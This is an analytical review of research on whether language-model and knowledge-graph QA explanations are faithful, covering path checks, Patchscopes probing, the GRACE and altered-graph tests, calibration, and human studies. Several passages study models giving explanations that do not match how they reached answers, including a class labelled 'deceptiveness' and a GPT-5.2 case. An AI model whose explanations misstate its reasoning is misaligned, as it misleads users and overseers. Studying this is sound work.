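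In the main test, six models from 2023 wrote their own reasoning for 1,421 questions from ComplexWebQuestions and 1,813 from GrailQA, another data set based on Freebase. Most of the questions needed two hops. Answer F1 exceeded path F1 by an average of 15.76 points on ComplexWebQuestions and 16.44 on GrailQA. These gaps are similar, but the models answered far fewer GrailQA questions correctly. The next table uses the paper's figures for the share of all questions with a right answer and the share with a valid path. A valid path has to reach the right answer, so subtracting the second share from the first gives the share of questions with a right answer but no valid path.

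| Model | ComplexWebQuestions: right answer (%) | Valid path (%) | Right answers without a valid path | GrailQA: right answer (%) | Valid path (%) | Right answers without a valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 24.6 | 31% | 15.9 | 2.1 | 87% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.4 | 16.9 | 40% | 11.5 | 1.4 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 36.4 | 24.7 | 32% | 16.6 | 1.9 | 89% |
| Vicuna 33B | 42.3 | 15.1 | 64% | 17.2 | 0.9 | 95% |
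| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 49.3 | 33.6 | 32% | 21.6 | 2.8 | 87% |
| ChatGPT | 48.2 | 35.9 | 26% | 21.6 | 3.8 | 82% |

Vicuna was the best model at judging paths it hadn't written, but the worst at writing its own. The table doesn't support the paper's claim that the problem grows with model size. The gap in percentage points widens with size on GrailQA but not on ComplexWebQuestions. But on both data sets, ChatGPT has the lowest share of right answers without a valid path.

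Some of these failures are the program's mistakes. Two doctoral students checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses on ComplexWebQuestions. When the program accepted a path, they agreed 95% of the time, but it accepted only 84% of the paths they considered correct. If those rates hold for all of ChatGPT's responses, about 41% had a correct path instead of 36%, and the share of right answers without a correct path falls from 26% to about 15%. There was no such check for GrailQA, where the very low scores make checking more necessary.

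### What a wrong path beside a right answer shows

A mismatch shows that the explanation is incorrect or incomplete, but not how the model found the answer. When the model in the cruzado example left the Brazilian real out of its steps, it may have recalled the currency of Brazil without writing that hop down, or it may have linked "Brazilian cruzado" directly with "Brazilian real". Nguyen and colleagues suspect that larger models often know the answer without reasoning, but their test can't distinguish these cases.

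A correct path also would not prove that the answer depended on it. Asked about the language of the country that contains Corfu, one model wrote that Corfu is in Greece and that the main language of Greece is Greek. This path is traceable and supports the answer, but a model could also connect Corfu with Greek directly. Because the steps come before the answer, we could test whether the answer depends on them by changing "Greece" to "Italy" in the written steps and letting the model continue. Nguyen and colleagues checked the steps but did not change them.

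Newer studies that use documents instead of graphs find the same mismatch. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, can give correct answers with flawed reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the GRACE test of altered graphs, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the supplied text still reached the right answer. In some of these traces the model had used a memorised fact instead of the text, and in others it had made a mistake and corrected it later.

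*REALHOP* (2026), from Tencent and Peking University, tests dependence more directly by removing the evidence for a particular hop from questions that a model has answered correctly, then measuring how often the model fails to recover the answer. When a model answers from its weights, there is no document to remove, so researchers have to look inside the network.

### Reading the bridge entity inside the model

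Bhan and colleagues gave models two-hop statements built from Wikidata, such as "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed Persona is". The bridge entity is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. They asked for a simple explanation only after the model had answered. The answer therefore can't have depended on the explanation, which is faithful only if it describes how the model reached the answer.

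A second model, Qwen3-32B, identifies the bridge entity named in the explanation. To test whether the first model had represented that entity while answering, Bhan and colleagues use a method called Patchscopes. They take the model's internal state at the last token of "Persona", by which point it has also processed the words about the director and the country. They then run the model on a new prompt containing the question "What is the following?", replace the state of a placeholder word with the one they took, and have the model generate a description. They do this for seven layers, inserting each state at two different places, which gives 14 descriptions. They count Bergman as present if any description mentions him.

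They chose these layers because *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had found that models work out the bridge entity in early layers, at the position of the first entity, and use it for the second hop in later layers. In that study, copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers with the best choice of layers. This suggests that the models often formed the necessary information too late to use it.

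Bhan and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the bridge entity it names appears in the descriptions. They also record whether the answer is right, whether the named entity is the true bridge, and whether the true bridge appears. This gives ten classes. The models answered only 7% to 22% of the full data set correctly, so the researchers sampled 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers for each model. The percentages below are shares of the right answers in the first five rows and of the wrong answers in the last five.

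| Answer | Bridge in the explanation | Bridge read inside the model | Name of the class | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | True bridge | Reliable oracle | 40.3 | 62.4 | 50.9 |
| Right | True | Not the true bridge | Explainer parrot | 17.7 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Right | Wrong | The named one | Alternative reasoning pathway | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Right | Wrong or missing | Only the true bridge | Deceptiveness or hallucination | 6.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
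| Right | Wrong or missing | Neither | Shortcut learning | 27.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | True | True bridge | Second-hop failure | 41.6 | 43.1 | 24.2 |
| Wrong | True | Not the true bridge | Explanation-prediction association | 14.4 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | The named one | First-hop failure | 16.0 | 17.1 | 8.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong or missing | Only the true bridge | Internal-external mismatch | 4.2 | 4.4 | 13.7 |
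| Wrong | Wrong or missing | Neither | Complete failure | 23.8 | 22.8 | 46.5 |

Gemma 2 27B named the true bridge for 77.7% of its right answers, but for about one in five of those, the bridge did not appear in any of the descriptions. These "explainer parrots" matter most for graph paths, because a check against the graph, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, would accept all of them along with the other explanations.

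In the opposite case, the explanation is wrong but may be faithful. On one question, a model correctly answered "Japan" and named Square Enix, a Japanese video game company, as the bridge. The data set has a different bridge, but Square Enix appeared in the descriptions. The model may have reached Japan through Square Enix, and if so, correcting the explanation would make it less faithful. Changing the second hop to ask for the founder instead of the country could expose the mistake, because Square Enix and the true bridge may have different founders.

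The class names are stronger than the observations justify. One example of "deceptiveness or hallucination" is a correct answer, "Germany", with an explanation that doesn't mention a bridge. Leaving out a step is a flaw in an explanation, but it is weak evidence of deception.

### How far to trust the reading

Bhan and colleagues describe their method as testing whether concepts influence the model's predictions. In a separate experiment on classifying news and legal texts, they remove a concept from the internal states and measure how the prediction changes. For two-hop questions, they only look for the bridge entity. A model could represent Bergman and still get "Sweden" from a direct link between the film and the country. To test whether the answer depends on Bergman, we would have to replace his representation with Akira Kurosawa's and check whether the answer changes to "Japan".

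It is also unclear whether the original run had worked out the bridge. The state taken from "Persona" may contain only the film and the request for its director. The new run receives that state at layer 3 or 4, so it has most of its layers left to work out Bergman itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They asked Llama 3.1 8B for facts such as a country's currency. Patchscopes recovered 38% of the answers on average across six tasks, while the same model scored 64% from the text alone. Good results on such tasks therefore can't show that the method reveals anything beyond the input. In controlled tests where the describing model knew facts that the other model lacked, it often supplied them from its own knowledge. If NeuroFaith uses the same model for both runs, they have the same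 knowledge, but the second run can still add facts that the first never used.

In an example from Bhan and colleagues, a model was asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. It correctly answered "William Chomsky", but explained that her husband was Morris Halle and that William Chomsky was Halle's father. Several descriptions of the model's internal state included "Noam Chomsky is a renowned American linguist and philosopher". Noam Chomsky was her husband, so the model seems to have represented the right husband internally while naming the wrong one in its explanation. But the state came from the end of the name "Carol Chomsky", and a model might well describe any state from the word "Chomsky" as the famous linguist. A useful control would be to take the state from a question about Carol Chomsky's birthplace. If that also produced "Noam Chomsky", the description would not show whether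 the model had worked out who her spouse was.

Patchscopes can miss information as well. Li and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the input text from the same kind of state. A model answering from the reconstruction got up to 44% of the currencies right, compared with 31% for Patchscopes. Misses on this scale could account for all of Gemma 2 27B's explainer parrots, because the table would look the same if every one of the model's correct explanations were faithful and Patchscopes missed one bridge entity in five.

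Some evidence also supports the readings. The original study, *Patchscopes* (2024), found the method more accurate than trained classifiers on six of twelve tasks and about as good on five more. Most of its weaker results came from later layers, which Bhan and colleagues avoid. They also tested the readings against the models' behaviour. Telling a model that Bergman directed *Persona* should help more if the model fails at the first hop than if it fails at the second. If the readings are accurate, explanations that they mark as faithful should be better at showing which hop failed. Bhan and colleagues tested this by giving hints for each hop, and by changing the second relation in questions that the models had answered correctly. Across three sizes of Gemma, eight of the nine scores favoured the explanations marked as faithful. The scores have no margins of error and vary widely, from −0.04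 to 1.18 on a scale where zero means no advantage. They suggest that the readings contain some information about how the models reason, but they aren't enough to judge whether a single explanation is faithful.

### Explanations that help to predict a model

An explanation may be useful even if nobody can establish that it is faithful in this detailed sense. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decision on a similar case. The study used no graph; its cases were written from rows of seven data tables, on subjects such as heart disease and income. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged each case and explained their verdicts. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's verdict on a second case that usually differed in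 one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

The explanations could also mislead. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such pair, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

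Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with those of a model from a different family that had given the same verdict, for example using Claude's explanations in place of GPT-5's. The GPT-5 models' own explanations eliminated 35.9% of the errors, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes, and the other families showed similar differences. A model's explanations do seem to contain some information specific to that model, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to its reasoning.

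## GRACE, which changes the graph while the question stays fixed

Changing a fact on a stated path and asking the question again directly tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Comparing the path with what the model knows doesn't test this. Minh Pham and three colleagues built *GRACE*, published in November 2026, to run this test on 4,028 questions. Each question comes with five versions of its evidence graph, for a total of 20,140 pairs of question and graph. The wording of the question and the positions of the answer options stay the same, so harder questions can't explain why a model does worse on one version than another.

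### Five versions of the Paris question

The questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, a data set that pairs each question with a database query over Wikidata. Pham and colleagues ran the queries to collect the facts behind each answer, then altered this evidence in four ways. The questions are multiple-choice, and one option is "insufficient information". For the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the five versions could look like this:

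| Version | Evidence graph | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Paris is the capital of France; France uses the euro | euro |
| Link cut | Paris is the capital of France; the currency fact is gone | insufficient information |
| Plausible distractors | The intact facts, plus other currencies, such as the yen in Japan | euro |
| Highly connected distractors | The intact facts, plus entities with many links, such as the United Nations | euro |
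| Answer replaced | Paris is the capital of France; France uses the yen | yen |

The two distractor versions are controls, because they add facts that are off the path and should not change the answer. The other two change the correct answer to one the researchers know in advance. When Raman and colleagues altered ConceptNet, they had no predicted answer to compare against, so they could only check whether accuracy fell.

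If a model still answers "euro" after the link is cut, its answer is unsupported, but the error doesn't show where the answer came from. The replaced version gives more evidence of the source, because "yen" suggests the model used the graph and "euro" suggests it used memory. But a model can also answer with a third currency, and a plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish that error from answering "euro".

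### How the plain model and the retrieval systems scored

Pham and colleagues first gave the whole graph to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It scored 62.76% on intact graphs, 62.14% with plausible distractors and 55.41% with a link cut. Its average over all five versions was 57.17%, so the other two, with highly connected distractors and with a replacement answer, averaged 52.8%. If the model scored the same with highly connected distractors as with plausible ones, it chose the replacement answer only about 43% of the time.

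So the model failed to choose "insufficient information" on nearly 45% of the cut graphs. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had reported the same tendency with retrieved text. When the text was not enough to answer a question, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also answered many such questions correctly, as a model would with "euro".

Four retrieval systems then searched the same evidence and passed what they found to the same generator. RAPTOR organises its material as a hierarchy, GraphRAG groups it into communities, LightRAG searches locally in the graph, and the FAICO-style system looks for connected pieces. The table gives accuracy in percent, with unusable outputs counted as wrong.

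| Version | RAPTOR | FAICO-style | LightRAG | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.16 | 31.33 | 49.29 | 13.95 |
| Link cut | 52.58 | 69.86 | 44.30 | 16.26 |
| Plausible distractors | 56.28 | 31.63 | 45.08 | 12.41 |
| Highly connected distractors | 55.88 | 31.26 | 48.37 | 15.39 |
| Answer replaced | 40.47 | 19.71 | 36.35 | 10.13 |
| Average | 53.48 | 36.76 | 44.68 | 13.63 |
| Usable outputs | 99.68 | 100.00 | 90.29 | 29.98 |

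GraphRAG's low scores mostly reflect technical failures, since about 45% of its usable outputs were correct. LightRAG ran on only 2,946 of the questions, and Pham and colleagues don't rank the systems on these results.

The FAICO-style system has the best score on cut graphs and does badly on everything else. A program that always chose "insufficient information" would score 100% on cut graphs and zero on the other four versions, so a high score there means little by itself. We want to know how often a system gets the same question right in both versions, because only then has its answer changed in the way the evidence requires. If it gets $a$ percent right on intact graphs and $b$ percent on cut ones, then

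$$a + b - 100 \;\le\; \text{percent right on both} \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

This calculation gives between 18% and 55% of questions for the plain model, and between 1% and 31% for the FAICO-style system, despite the latter's lead on cut graphs. For RAPTOR on intact and replaced graphs, it gives between 3% and 40%, so we can be sure that RAPTOR's answer changed with the graph on only about 3% of questions.

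Another experiment shows that accuracy on intact graphs is a poor measure of whether a model uses them. Pham and colleagues trained small networks, or gates, to predict from the question alone whether the model could answer without evidence, and to withhold the evidence if so. One gate supplied evidence for only 31.58% of questions. Accuracy on intact graphs was 59.53%, compared with 60.90% when the model always received evidence, but accuracy on graphs with the answer replaced fell from 42.38% to 32.72%. Because the question is the same for all five versions of the graph, the gate couldn't distinguish between them and sometimes withheld a graph that conflicted with the model's memory. Another gate, which supplied evidence for 88.41% of questions, raised average accuracy across the five versions by 1.40 points.

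### Relevant facts can be insufficient

The method that Pham and colleagues propose has two parts. The first, QCFSE, uses attention over the graph to judge which facts bear on the question, and guides the generator towards them. The second is a gate that estimates whether the graph supports an answer at all, and abstains if it seems not to. The generator and the facts it receives stay the same throughout, so the comparison isolates how the system uses the evidence. These are the accuracies for three of the five versions:

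| Version | Plain model (%) | With guidance (%) | With guidance and gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Link cut | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |
| Plausible distractors | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |

Guidance helps in every version where the graph supports an answer, and the largest gain, 7.55 points, comes where the answer has been replaced. When a link is missing, guidance hurts by about 8 points. The remaining facts are still relevant to the question, so the guidance directs the model to them, and the model answers as if they were enough.

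Suppose the graph no longer gives France's currency but still records that Paris is the capital of France and that France belongs to the European Union. A system that highlights relevant facts would pick out both. A reader who sees them beside the answer "euro" will probably accept it, but they don't prove it, because Sweden also belongs to the European Union and uses the krona. The highlighted facts would mislead a reader who took them as proof, even if they faithfully showed what led the model to its answer.

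QCFSE had the information needed to detect the gap, since in validation it always scored an intact graph above the cut version of the same graph. But the system did not use low scores to decide when to abstain until the researchers added the gate. With the gate, average accuracy over all five versions rises from the plain model's 57.17% to 62.78%, a gain of 5.61 points (95% confidence interval 5.04 to 6.17). The minimum possible share of questions answered correctly in both the intact and cut versions rises from 18% to 37%.

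The gain on cut graphs may be partly an artefact, because about 99% of them contain the words "Unknown entity" and the gate could have learned to react to those words. It probably uses other signals as well, since it also abstains too often on graphs with plausible distractors, where nothing is missing. But ordinary gaps in Wikidata aren't labelled this way, so the gate might do worse on them. The same cue makes the plain model's result look worse, since it kept naming answers despite a sign in nearly every cut graph that something was missing.

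### What GRACE leaves untested

Most systems that write free answers lack the explicit "insufficient information" option that Qwen had here, so they may give unsupported answers more often. The plain model and QCFSE also received their graphs ready-made, so their scores don't include the errors a system makes when searching millions of triples. All the questions come from one data set and one type of query, and the comparison between the plain model and QCFSE uses a single generator, a fairly small model for 2026.

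*GRACE* tests dependence on the evidence as a whole, which is its main limit for assessing the paths themselves. If a system answers "yen" after the replacement but prints a path through Tokyo and Japan, it still gets full marks, because the score depends only on the answer. To test a displayed path, we would have to alter the facts the system printed, then separately alter facts it had received but left out. The replacement also changes only the end of the supporting evidence, so a model could copy the one currency in the graph without connecting Paris to France.

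### Altered answers in the paths of RoG and GCR

*Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's master's thesis (Politecnico di Milano, academic year 2025–2026), comes closer to testing the systems that place paths in the prompt. It also separates the two kinds of error that GRACE's accuracy score combines. The thesis counts an answer as adherent if it matches the altered fact, resistant if it matches the original, and incorrect if it matches neither.

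Dell'Oro removed faulty questions from WebQuestionsSP, which left 1,462. He then made four altered versions of each question's graph, replacing the correct answers wherever they appeared. The instructions for altering names give the example of Benjamin Franklin, who becomes Thomas Washington in the slight version, Yi Zhou in the significant version and Benjamjam Franklerford in the comical version. The fourth version mostly uses meaningless eight-character codes. RoG and GCR retrieved paths from these graphs with their own fine-tuned models, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the final answers. Its prompt included an instruction to rely solely on the paths and a warning that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible.

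The most informative results come from questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without any paths and for which the system retrieved a correct path. On these questions, the answer the model remembers differs from the one the path gives. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each, and the remaining answers matched neither.

| Alteration | GCR: altered answer | GCR: original answer | RoG: altered answer | RoG: original answer |
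|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72 | 11 | 57 | 26 |
| Significant | 59 | 13 | 46 | 24 |
| Comical | 69 | 12 | 50 | 31 |
| Meaningless code | 28 | 28 | 8 | 50 |

These figures are some of the best evidence in favour of paths in prompts. With GCR's paths, GPT-4.1-nano switched from a correct answer to a slightly altered one 72% of the time. A model may therefore follow a path even when it can answer without one. So the paths may matter even though, as we saw earlier, a language model without a graph might have answered most of the questions that RoG and GCR get right.

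The 11% and 26% of answers that stayed the same matter just as much to a reader, because before the alteration they would have appeared beside a correct path with nothing to show that the path was unnecessary. The proportions might differ in ordinary use. An odd-looking fact may make the model less likely to follow the path, while the strict wording of the prompt makes it more likely to.

It isn't clear that memory was the main obstacle. If it were, the model should have followed the paths more often on questions it couldn't answer alone. With GCR, it followed them slightly less often on those questions, 67% of the time for slight alterations and 58% for significant ones. Some of those questions may simply be harder, and the division into known and unknown is rough. When Dell'Oro inspected 100 answers that the models had given without paths and that had been marked wrong, 44 were correct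 but missing from the data set's labels. Still, many failures to follow the path probably have more ordinary causes, such as other paths in the prompt that lead elsewhere. Such paths might also explain GCR's lead over RoG, since 59% to 64% of GCR's paths through the altered graphs were correct, compared with 49% of RoG's.

Most of the failures happened after retrieval. On the altered graphs, the prompt contained a correct path for between 70% and 86% of the answers that didn't match the altered fact.

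The meaningless codes show a problem with using invented entities to keep memory out of a test. The model can't have memorized the code, but it may reasonably treat it as corrupted data and ignore it. A made-up name that looks real would be a fairer test. Some of the other replacements may have looked wrong too. The thesis prints identical instructions for altering places and people, and both require a first and a last name. Unless this is a printing error, the answers to some of the 500 questions about places became people's names, and a model that rejected Yi Zhou as somebody's birthplace was not necessarily relying on memory.

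Dell'Oro also tested the larger GPT-4.1, but on only 86 questions. On the questions it could already answer, it followed GCR's slightly altered paths 72% of the time and RoG's 53%. The margins of error are more than ten points either way, so we can't tell whether the larger model behaves differently.

Think-on-Graph found no path for about 77% of questions with GPT-4.1-nano and about half with GPT-4.1, which left very little to interpret. When it did find a path, it gave the altered answer at most 7% of the time. It prompts the model to use the retrieved facts "and your knowledge", whereas the prompts for RoG and GCR forbid the model from using its own knowledge, so some of the resistance to the altered graph follows from the instructions. Even when it had a path through the unaltered graph, it found the right answer only 29% to 45% of the time. Something in the set-up may have been broken,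 and Dell’Oro left the system out of the main comparison.

### Asking a model to assume that its paths were poor

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, instead keep the retrieved paths the same and change only the instructions, although they describe this as a causal intervention on the paths. The model first answers from the paths. In a second prompt, they tell it to assume that this answer is wrong because the paths were of poor quality, and in a third, to assume that it used the paths improperly. The aim is calibration, meaning that the system's stated confidence should match how often it is right.

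The system, Ca2KG, then has the model assign each distinct answer $a$ a probability $c_j(a)$ under each of the three prompts $j$, and combines them into a score:

$$\text{CCI}(a) = \bar{c}(a)\,\Big(1 - \big(\max_j c_j(a) - \min_j c_j(a)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\bar{c}(a)$ is the average of the three probabilities, and the second factor is meant to penalise an answer whose probability varies between prompts. But the instructions also tell the model to set an answer's probability to the share of the three responses that agree with it, which is the same under every prompt. If the model follows them, the variation is always zero and the score is just a vote. In one of the paper's examples, the system is asked for the capital of Argentina and answers "argentina" first, then "buenos aires" twice. Buenos Aires should therefore get 0.67 under all three prompts, but the printed values are 0.62, 0.68 and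 0.80, so the penalty here reflects the model's failure to follow the instructions.

Ren and colleagues tested Ca2KG on WebQuestionsSP and on MetaQA, a set of generated questions about films. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is ideal.

| Task | Standard system: accuracy (%) | Error | Ca2KG without the two extra prompts: accuracy (%) | Error | Full Ca2KG: accuracy (%) | Error |
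|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one hop | 55.4 | 0.433 | 86.5 | 0.134 | 87.6 | 0.067 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 17.7 | 0.821 | 81.7 | 0.172 | 89.6 | 0.055 |
| WebQuestionsSP, one hop | 34.0 | 0.646 | 75.2 | 0.245 | 76.9 | 0.196 |
| WebQuestionsSP, three hops | 3.1 | 0.908 | 79.1 | 0.213 | 81.9 | 0.108 |

The standard system is badly overconfident, most of all in the last row, where it is right 3% of the time. Without the two extra prompts, 76 of the 79 points of accuracy improvement in that row remain, so most of the improvement must come from some other difference, perhaps the wording of the first prompt. The extra prompts mainly improve calibration, because asking again lets the confidence fall when the answers disagree. Without them there is only one answer to vote on, so the confidence would always be 100% and the calibration error should roughly equal the share of wrong answers,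 as it does in all four rows.

A reader could use that confidence as a warning, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on the path. In the Argentina example, the model may have read the path more carefully the second time, or it may have remembered the capital once the prompt called its first answer wrong. Replacing Buenos Aires with another city in the retrieved path, as Dell'Oro did with answers in WebQuestionsSP, would help distinguish these two explanations.

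## Whether people judge answers better when shown a path

People who use these systems usually can't edit the graph and ask again. They see an answer, a path and perhaps a confidence score, and have to decide whether to believe the answer. A path helps if it leads them to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. If they accept more right and wrong answers alike, the path has only raised their confidence.

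No controlled study appears to report how often people catch wrong answers with and without a graph path. The nearest experiments each lack part of that comparison, and the best evidence comes from systems that show text instead of paths. These experiments also don't test whether people who have seen a system's paths can predict its answer to a new question. Mayne and colleagues tested that kind of prediction, but they used language models as readers and explanations that were not paths.

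### What ratings can't tell us

Several evaluations only ask people what they think of the explanations, which doesn't show whether the explanations improve their decisions. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two life-science graduates rated ten paths from a new system, REx, for satisfaction, and their ratings favoured REx over MINERVA on all ten. In *QA2Explanation*, Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh (2020) surveyed non-expert users of a graph question-answering system and found that explanations improved their perceptions of it.

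Ratings are also a poor guide to what influenced the model. For each answer from their commonsense system, Chan and colleagues showed people the paths with the highest, middle and lowest scores for effect on the model's prediction. People found all three about equally useful, with the middle one slightly ahead. They tended to rate paths for right answers higher, but they could see the correct answer while rating.

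### Doctors judging drug predictions

The closest thing to a controlled test of graph paths comes from *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TxGNN, a graph neural network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. TxGNN uses a medical knowledge graph with about 8 million edges and displays paths between the drug and the disease. One path connects amyl nitrite to a rare disorder of water balance through two genes and congestive heart failure.

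Twelve medical experts each judged 16 of the model's predictions, 12 of which were correct. They saw paths with some predictions and only a confidence score with others. Huang and colleagues varied the order and balanced the two conditions across participants. With paths, the experts' accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.0443) and their confidence was 49% higher (p = 0.0041), but they took longer to decide.

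The accuracy figure combines right and wrong predictions, which makes it hard to interpret when three-quarters of the predictions are right. Suppose the experts accept a share $p$ of the predictions without being able to tell right from wrong. Their accuracy is then

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p.$$

If the experts accept half of the predictions, they are right 50% of the time. If the paths persuade them to accept 96%, they are right 73% of the time, which is 46% higher. So persuasion alone could produce the whole improvement, if the published figure is a relative increase. This is realistic, because eight of the twelve experts said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations. The extra time they took suggests that they were thinking about the paths, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. To separate the two effects, we need the acceptance rate for the four wrong predictions,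 which account for only 48 of the 192 judgments, split between the two conditions.

TxGNN's explanations have better evidence of faithfulness than most. When Huang and colleagues kept only the edges that their method marked as important, about 15% of the graph, a standard measure of predictive performance fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This supports the selected edges as a whole, but not necessarily each displayed path.

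### TRACE and the missing comparison

Ramkumar (2025), in *An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering*, a master's thesis at MIT, presents TRACE, a tool that draws a small piece of the graph and highlights the answer path in green. Its evaluation measured accuracy as well as preference. Five undergraduates and seven postgraduates, all familiar with graph-based interfaces, worked through six questions. TRACE showed a right answer for three of them and a wrong answer for the other three. Combining the percentages for the two groups gives the number of participants who were correct on each question:

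| Length of path | Right answer shown | Wrong answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Two hops | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Three hops | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The participants caught two-thirds of the errors overall, but only half of those on the longest path. This is plausible because a longer path has more steps to check and a more cluttered drawing. But each cell in the table represents a single question, so one unusually easy or hard question could have created the difference.

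The larger problem is that every participant saw a path, so we can't tell whether they would have caught fewer errors without one, or whether they already knew some of the answers. One participant commented that a path should have ended at Henry VIII instead of England. Someone could make that correction just by noticing that the question asks for a person and the answer is a country.

Participants rated the path for the wrong one-hop answer at about 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness, almost the same as the path for the right one. These ratings don't show whether paths help people judge answers either, because the path for the wrong answer may have helped participants see the error, or some of them may have found it convincing.

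A much larger study also lacks a comparison. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes EXPLAIGNN, which answers questions from a mixture of sources and displays five pieces of evidence. Crowd workers judged 1,200 of its answers, half of them wrong. The analysis excluded cases in which workers relied on prior knowledge or common sense, or found the question unclear. Workers judged 76.1% of the remaining 771 correctly. They were certain about most of their judgments, including about 70% of the mistaken ones. Proving that the explanations are useful, as the paper claims to do, would require knowing how well workers judge answers without them.

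### Noticing a false step

A reader can also use a path to check individual facts. In *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice false facts in a path. They showed 164 participants film recommendations with explanations that included accurate paths, such as one linking two films through a shared actress, and paths with connections a model had made up. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned one that explanations might contain errors.

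| Group | Reported an error in a false path (%) | Reported an error in an accurate path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 33.3 | 10.7 |
| Warning | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Without a warning, participants missed two-thirds of the errors. Warning them made their judgments worse, as they then reported errors more often in accurate paths than in false ones. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at finding errors.

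The ratings partly explain how people can fail to notice that a path is false. In the group without a warning, false paths scored higher for transparency than the plain explanation "because you watched" another film (2.00 against 1.66 out of 3), but lower for trust (1.51 against 1.67). Participants apparently found the format informative even when the content made them uneasy. The comparison between true and false paths is imperfect because the researchers wrote the true ones by hand.

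Software can prevent this kind of error by allowing only paths that exist in the graph, as GCR does. That is a good reason to build the check into the system instead of leaving it to readers. This check doesn't help when a path's facts are all true. Film recommendations have no right answer, so they can't show us how people use such paths.

### Evidence text helps people catch errors

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment on ordinary question answering, though it used text passages rather than graph paths as explanations. Crowd workers were each given 40 questions, with answers from a system that was right half the time. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each of the seven conditions had 75 workers, who either heard or read the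 answer, with or without a confidence score and a passage from Wikipedia.

Workers who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of cases correctly. The table shows the results when they also got the system's confidence, and then evidence as well. The last column can be calculated from the other two because half the answers were right.

| Information given with the answer | Correct judgments (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%, approximate) |
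|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1 | 40 | 76 |
| Confidence and a sentence, spoken | 75.6 | 34 | 85 |
| Confidence and a sentence, on screen | 74.7 | 32 | 81 |
| Confidence and a paragraph, on screen | 77.6 | 30 | 85 |

In every row with evidence, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did without it, so the evidence helped them tell the two apart. They still accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers. The spoken comparison is the cleanest because there was no on-screen condition without evidence.

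Workers' opinions hardly reflected these differences. At least 80% found the information helpful in every condition with a confidence score, and half found the answer alone helpful. An evaluation based only on opinions would have missed most of the experiment's findings.

Schuff, Adel and Vu studied a problem closer to that of graph paths in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020). They used HotpotQA questions that required facts from two Wikipedia articles. An existing system chose its answer and its supporting sentences separately, so the sentences it displayed might not match the ones it had used. Schuff and colleagues built a version that selects sentences and erases all the others before choosing an answer. They also tried training the original design to keep its answers and explanations consistent.

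Forty participants judged answers to 25 questions, each seeing the output of one system or the data set's own answers and explanations. Compared with the original system, the version that erases sentences raised the share of correct judgments by 9.17% and reduced wrongly accepted answers by 9.25%. The version with changed training raised correct judgments by 10.79% and reduced wrongly accepted answers by 6.43%. These differences come from small groups, and the systems gave different answers, so the explanations may not account for all of them. Participants also underestimated the accuracy of the version that erases sentences, which suggests some of the drop in wrongly accepted answers came from general scepticism.

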